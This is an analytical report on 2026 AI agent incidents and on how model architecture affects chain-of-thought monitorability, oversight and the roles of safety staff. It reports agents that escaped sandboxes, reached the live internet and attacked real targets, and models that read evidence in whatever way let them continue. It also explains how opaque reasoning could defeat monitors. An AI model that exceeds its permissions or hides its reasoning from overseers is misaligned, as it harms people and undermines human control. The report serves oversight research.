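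Companies can report only what they find, and they may not look until something prompts them. A letter to Anthropic from the office of US Rep. Casar points out that the earliest of the three incidents went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a fourth incident from January. A second search covered roughly 481 million transcripts, selected 9.2 million for closer review and found nothing else as serious. The second search was thorough, but it looked for misuse of internet access, and a model can also deceive a user or falsify its results without going online.

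The published cases are also a poor basis for estimating how common misconduct is. By October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents, The Straits Times reports, but readers can't calculate a rate without knowing how many tasks those agents carried out. A company that searches hard and publishes what it finds can look worse than one that does neither. METR has documented dozens of further incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. METR wants developers to log incidents systematically and independent researchers to investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation.

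First explanations of incidents deserve particular caution. In July, Anthropic described its three incidents as closer to operational failures and suggested that Claude had attacked real targets because it thought they were simulated. After further experiments, Anthropic concluded that the models had tended to interpret the evidence in whatever way let them continue. It said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had written. Anthropic deserves credit for the correction, but many incidents are never investigated a second time, so the first explanation may be the only one outsiders see.

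Outside investigators help, but the company sets the limits of their work. Wijk and colleagues received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts but had only six days on site. Their scope excluded earlier incidents from training and OpenAI's planned remedies, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. They reported that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise. Their work is good evidence of what the agents did during those days in July, but it cannot independently confirm OpenAI's account of how training produced the behaviour, or whether the remedies will work.

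Neither investigation tests whether architecture played a part. OpenAI's explanation concerns rewards, impossible tasks, persistence and communication between agents. After the breach, OpenAI changed its training data, rewards, isolation and monitoring within a short period, so even a long stretch without another incident would not show which change had helped.

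## Job descriptions and guidance for architecture researchers

The published investigations of this year's incidents did not examine architecture, and safety policies mostly leave it to the developer. Within a company, a fairly small group of researchers chooses the architecture, and employers describe these researchers' work in job advertisements. The advertisements show what a company wants applicants to care about and how it divides duties among teams, though they can't show how it settles disagreements.

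### Whose job safety is

OpenAI's *Researcher, Training* is a job on the team that designs the architecture of the company's flagship models. The duties are to develop new architectures "to improve model intelligence", run experiments, optimise performance and help with infrastructure. Safety appears only in the description of a suitable applicant, who should be "motivated by safely deploying LLMs in the real world". The London version lists the same duties and trait. The San Francisco version lists GPT4-Turbo, GPT-4o and o1-mini as recent examples of the team's work, so it may be a couple of years out of date.

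Anthropic mentions safety more often. In *Research Engineer, Pre-training*, it asks for people who care about the effects of their work on society, and describes the job as contributing to "safe, steerable, and trustworthy AI systems". But the listed duties are ordinary research and engineering on architecture, algorithms, data and optimisers. The sample projects include speeding up new attention mechanisms and comparing how efficiently different transformers use computing power. One project, on visualising a model's internals, could help with oversight, though Anthropic doesn't present it that way.

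Two Google DeepMind job posts include the company's standard statement that safety and ethics are its highest priority, but neither lists a safety task for the engineer. *Research Engineer, Pretraining, DeepMind* (2026) is about "inference-optimized model design", which means designing a model to run cheaply and quickly once customers use it. *Research Engineer, Gemini Large Scale Pretraining, DeepMind* (2026) is about keeping large training runs and their code working.

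The main exception is OpenAI's *Researcher, Pretraining Safety*, a job advertised on 31 October 2025 in its Safety Systems department, which is separate from Training. The researcher would look for unsafe behaviour in early-stage models, choose pretraining data that reduces later risks, and explore "safe-by-design architectures", which OpenAI says are meant to give more control over a model's capabilities. That goal sounds closer to modules that switch dangerous knowledge on and off than to readable reasoning, but the advertisement is too short to be sure.

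The same researcher would introduce "safety-oriented loss functions". OpenAI doesn't specify them, but a common way to build one is to add a penalty to the usual prediction error:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × safety penalty

Training then lowers the total. When λ is zero, the penalty has no effect. As λ rises, training trades more accuracy in predicting text for a lower penalty. The advertisement doesn't specify whether the safety researcher or the training team would choose λ.

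Anthropic also has safety staff who work with the designers. Its *Research Engineer, Interpretability* posting, for a team that studies how trained models compute their answers, mentions an "Interpretability Architectures project" with Pretraining. At Google DeepMind, the staff responsible for safety seem to work further from model design. *Research Scientist, Gemini Safety* describes the Gemini Safety team as "accountable for the safety and fairness behavior" of the latest models. *Senior Staff Research Scientist, Gemini Safety Post-Training, DeepMind* describes a role on that team and names AGI Safety and the post-training organisation as its partners.

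So the laboratories want designers to care about safety but mostly assign the duty to others. There is a good case for this: specialists know the tests better and have less reason to defend a design they didn't create. But they may see the design too late to change it without repeating the pretraining. Researchers from all three companies have already advised developers to weigh monitorability in their decisions, in a 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues.

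### What the industry's own guidance asks

The clearest advice to designers from the industry itself is in the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026), published on 27 January. It recommends four norms:

- Developers should create standard tests of monitorability and, where appropriate, report the results with their models.
- All else equal, they should avoid training chains of thought to "look nice". The Forum also declines to recommend publishing internal reasoning, because public scrutiny might push companies to sanitise it.
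- All else equal, they should prefer architectures that need a chain of thought for long sequential reasoning, at least until other methods give similar insight into a model.
- They should use monitorability scores to guide decisions about algorithms, data and architecture.

The third norm is much more demanding than any law or company policy, but the Forum weakens it by calling its recommendations "one consideration among many". Its example of a good reason to depart from them is process supervision, in which a grader scores the reasoning steps as well as the result. That method might make models safer overall even though it puts pressure on the chain of thought.

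As an example of following the norms, the Forum suggests that a developer might reject a change that makes a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much less legible. The brief offers no way to weigh capability against legibility in harder cases, such as a large gain in capability for a modest loss of legibility.

It also treats the need for a chain of thought as something an architecture either has or lacks. A model that runs its layers twice still has to write out its reasoning when a task is long enough, so its developer could claim to follow the norm, and so could the developer of a model that runs them four times. The Forum wrote this seven months before the dispute about GPT-6 Astra, and a version written today would probably need a numerical threshold.

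### Six questions to ask before a large run

A design team can turn this guidance into questions and answer most of them with small pilot models before it pays for a large run. The last column of the table is a suggestion, since the Forum doesn't say who should see which result.

| Question | What to measure | Who should see it |
|---|---|---|
| Can people read the reasoning? | Opaque serial depth; no-CoT capability and monitorability scores of pilot models | The safety team and an outside evaluator |
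| Will existing tests and probes still work? | Share of known misconduct the monitors catch, at the current rate of false alarms | The staff who run the monitoring |
| Can the developer keep hazardous knowledge out, or remove it? | Hazardous-knowledge scores with and without filtering; fine-tuning needed to restore the knowledge | The testers who apply capability thresholds, and government specialists |
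| Can the model's computation change after testing? | Depth and test results at the highest settings the software allows | Whoever approves the release, and the engineers who run the model |
| Can the company reverse the release? | Time taken by a rehearsed return to the previous model | Release managers and major customers |
| What does each safeguard cost? | Extra computing power, waiting time and lost performance | The people who make the final decision |

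The team can calculate depth from the plan alone. It needs trained pilot models to measure monitorability, but it can use the tests OpenAI has published. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also provides a way to filter out test questions whose results are mostly noise. An outside evaluator could use the same material to check the team's figures.

A model's ability to reason without writing out its steps is worth measuring in a pilot, before the product is finished, because it can increase sharply from one model to another. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* cites an independent test in which Astra's odds of completing a reasoning task without a chain of thought were 8.6 times those of the next best model. If that other model succeeded 20% of the time (odds of 0.25), Astra would succeed about 68% of the time (odds of 2.15).

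A new architecture could break the activation probes in a monitoring system like OpenAI's, and a model that writes less would leave the automated investigators with less to examine. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI tested its system by replaying records of the Hugging Face incident, and that the system raised an alert around 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox.

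A design team could run the same replay with monitors built for its new architecture. But the records contain the old models' reasoning, and a new model might have written much less in the same situation. So the team should also put its pilot model in a simulation of the incident and give the monitors whatever it writes.

Work on hazardous knowledge leaves the least room for delay, because data filters and removable modules have to be in place before pretraining. Small pilot models contain too little knowledge about weapons for a direct test to reveal much. A team can substitute a harmless subject, as Rathi and Radford did with medicine, but should then repeat the test on the large model. Governments may need the detailed results, but publishing them could show attackers which missing knowledge to restore.

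Engineers often change how a model runs after its release. They might add loops for difficult queries or share stored vectors between layers to save memory, and either change could add opaque depth without retraining. The approval should therefore state the highest settings tested, and testers should repeat the tests before an engineer exceeds them.

OpenAI took about a day to roll GPT-4o back to an older version. A rollback can take longer if the new architecture needs different software and the company has already taken down the old software, which a rehearsal would reveal. A company can't roll back copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so the other answers have to be better before such a release.

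The people who decide on a safeguard should see its benefits alongside its drawbacks. If an engineering team sees only that monitoring slows its model down, it will want less monitoring. The comparison should also be between equally capable models, as in OpenAI's work on the monitorability tax, because a cheaper model that performs worse isn't a fair alternative.

### Two designs with the same score

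Suppose a laboratory has two candidate designs that score the same on its benchmarks. Design A runs 60 layers once for each token and writes 8,000 tokens of reasoning per problem. Design B runs the same 60 layers twice for each token and writes 4,000. With a hidden size of 8,192 and texts of up to 131,072 tokens, the depth formula gives these figures:

| | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Layer passes per token | 60 | 120 |
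| Reasoning tokens | 8,000 | 4,000 |
| Layer passes for the reasoning | 480,000 | 480,000 |
| Opaque serial depth | 5,160 | 10,320 |

The two designs do the same amount of work on the reasoning, but an overseer gets a readable token after every 60 layers in A and only after every 120 in B. Since all else is equal, the Forum's third norm favours A.

But the two models need equal compute only if the question is very short, because both also have to process the prompt, and B runs its layers twice for that too. With a prompt of 20,000 tokens, A needs 60 × 28,000 = 1.68 million layer passes and B needs 120 × 24,000 = 2.88 million, or 71% more. B saves some attention computation because its chain of thought is shorter. B might therefore need less compute for short puzzles, and A for long documents or large code repositories, so the laboratory needs to know what its customers will do with the model.

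B writes half as much as A, but it isn't necessarily half as monitorable, because A's other 4,000 tokens could be repetition. Exame also reports that a monitor in the British simulation missed more violations after reading the full reasoning, so more text doesn't always help. The laboratory should give both designs the same tests with the same monitor. Suppose the monitor catches 80% of A's misconduct and 70% of B's, and wrongly flags 5% of innocent cases for each. The g-mean² scores are then 0.76 for A and about 0.67 for B.

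The number of cases determines how convincing that gap is. With 100 cases of misconduct per design, the standard error of the difference between 80% and 70% is about 6 percentage points, so chance could easily produce the gap. With 400 cases, the standard error falls to about 3 points and the gap becomes fairly convincing. The laboratory should also train each pilot more than once, in case one run was lucky.

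A second test would have both models answer without writing out any working. If they fail the same difficult tasks, B's extra depth has made little practical difference so far. If B completes tasks for which A needs a page of working, an overseer can no longer read how those tasks were done, and the laboratory should check whether any of them would help a model sabotage work or escape its restrictions.

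The number of loops also matters, because a fourth would take B past the ceiling of 17,000 that Sheffield and colleagues found among open-weight models. B is much easier to defend if the software can't run more than two loops and the loops don't share stored vectors.

The laboratory could also try to repair B with the extra training stage that Bakker and Anwar propose, but it should count B's reasoning tokens afterwards. If B's reasoning grew back to 8,000 tokens, B would need 960,000 layer passes, twice as many as A, and the laboratory would have little reason to build it.

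If B is as easy to monitor as A, with a fixed number of loops, the laboratory could reasonably pick whichever is cheaper for its customers. If B is clearly harder to monitor, the laboratory should pick A, because B is not more capable in a way that would make up for the loss. A real choice would probably be less clear. For example, B might score three points higher while a competitor's launch is a month away.

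### Who decides when speed and safety conflict

Company policies name the people who approve risky training and releases, such as Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer. A choice between A and B comes before those approvals. None of the job advertisements gives a safety researcher the power to reject a design. OpenAI's pretraining safety researcher would "explore" architectures and work with other teams. The training team's managers probably make the choice, and their job advertisements emphasise intelligence and efficiency.

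Many people doubt that competing developers will keep following such advice. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members compete with one another, warns that technical and commercial pressures could make a model's reasoning impossible to read. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a LessWrong post from September, argues that there is no promising backup plan, and that within a year chain-of-thought monitoring very probably won't be able to do what OpenAI asks of it.

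Three former OpenAI safety researchers want a firmer rule than the Forum's. According to Understanding AI, they think companies that rely on monitorability should not go ahead with developments that reduce it further. That rule would exclude B if it were clearly less monitorable, even if it scored higher. It would be easier to enforce than a preference that applies "all else equal", but a laboratory that was alone in following it could fall behind.

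The three, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, lost their jobs around the start of October. Korbak says OpenAI told him he was dismissed for how he communicated with METR, which was part of his work, but he believes the real reason was his concern about monitorability. Balesni says OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says she was dismissed over access to an executive's email, and that she had asked the company to remove that access. OpenAI says all three mishandled sensitive information and that the decisions had nothing to do with their raising safety concerns.

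Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI published its unwelcome November findings with Korbak still listed as an author, but as Understanding AI points out, the remaining employees have to guess what is safe to say. A written list of who may see each measurement, agreed before a run starts, would help them. An employee who sent the depth figures to an evaluator on the list would then be following a procedure.

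There is also a commercial argument for readable models. A business that lets an agent change its code or make payments will want to know why the agent did something strange. Readable reasoning can also save the developer time. Business Today reports that when a model in training reached the live internet in September, OpenAI's monitors flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. With less to read, staff might take longer to find out what happened, and every pause would be more expensive.

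This argument is stronger for a company's own use of its models than for sales. Customers often can't see a model's full chain of thought, so they have trouble comparing products on monitorability. They notice a lower price on every bill, while a monitoring failure might affect them once in several years or never. OpenAI released Astra on the same day it admitted the model was harder to monitor. Large customers could still put some pressure on developers by asking for monitorability scores before signing a contract. This would be easier if companies followed the Forum's first norm and published the scores.
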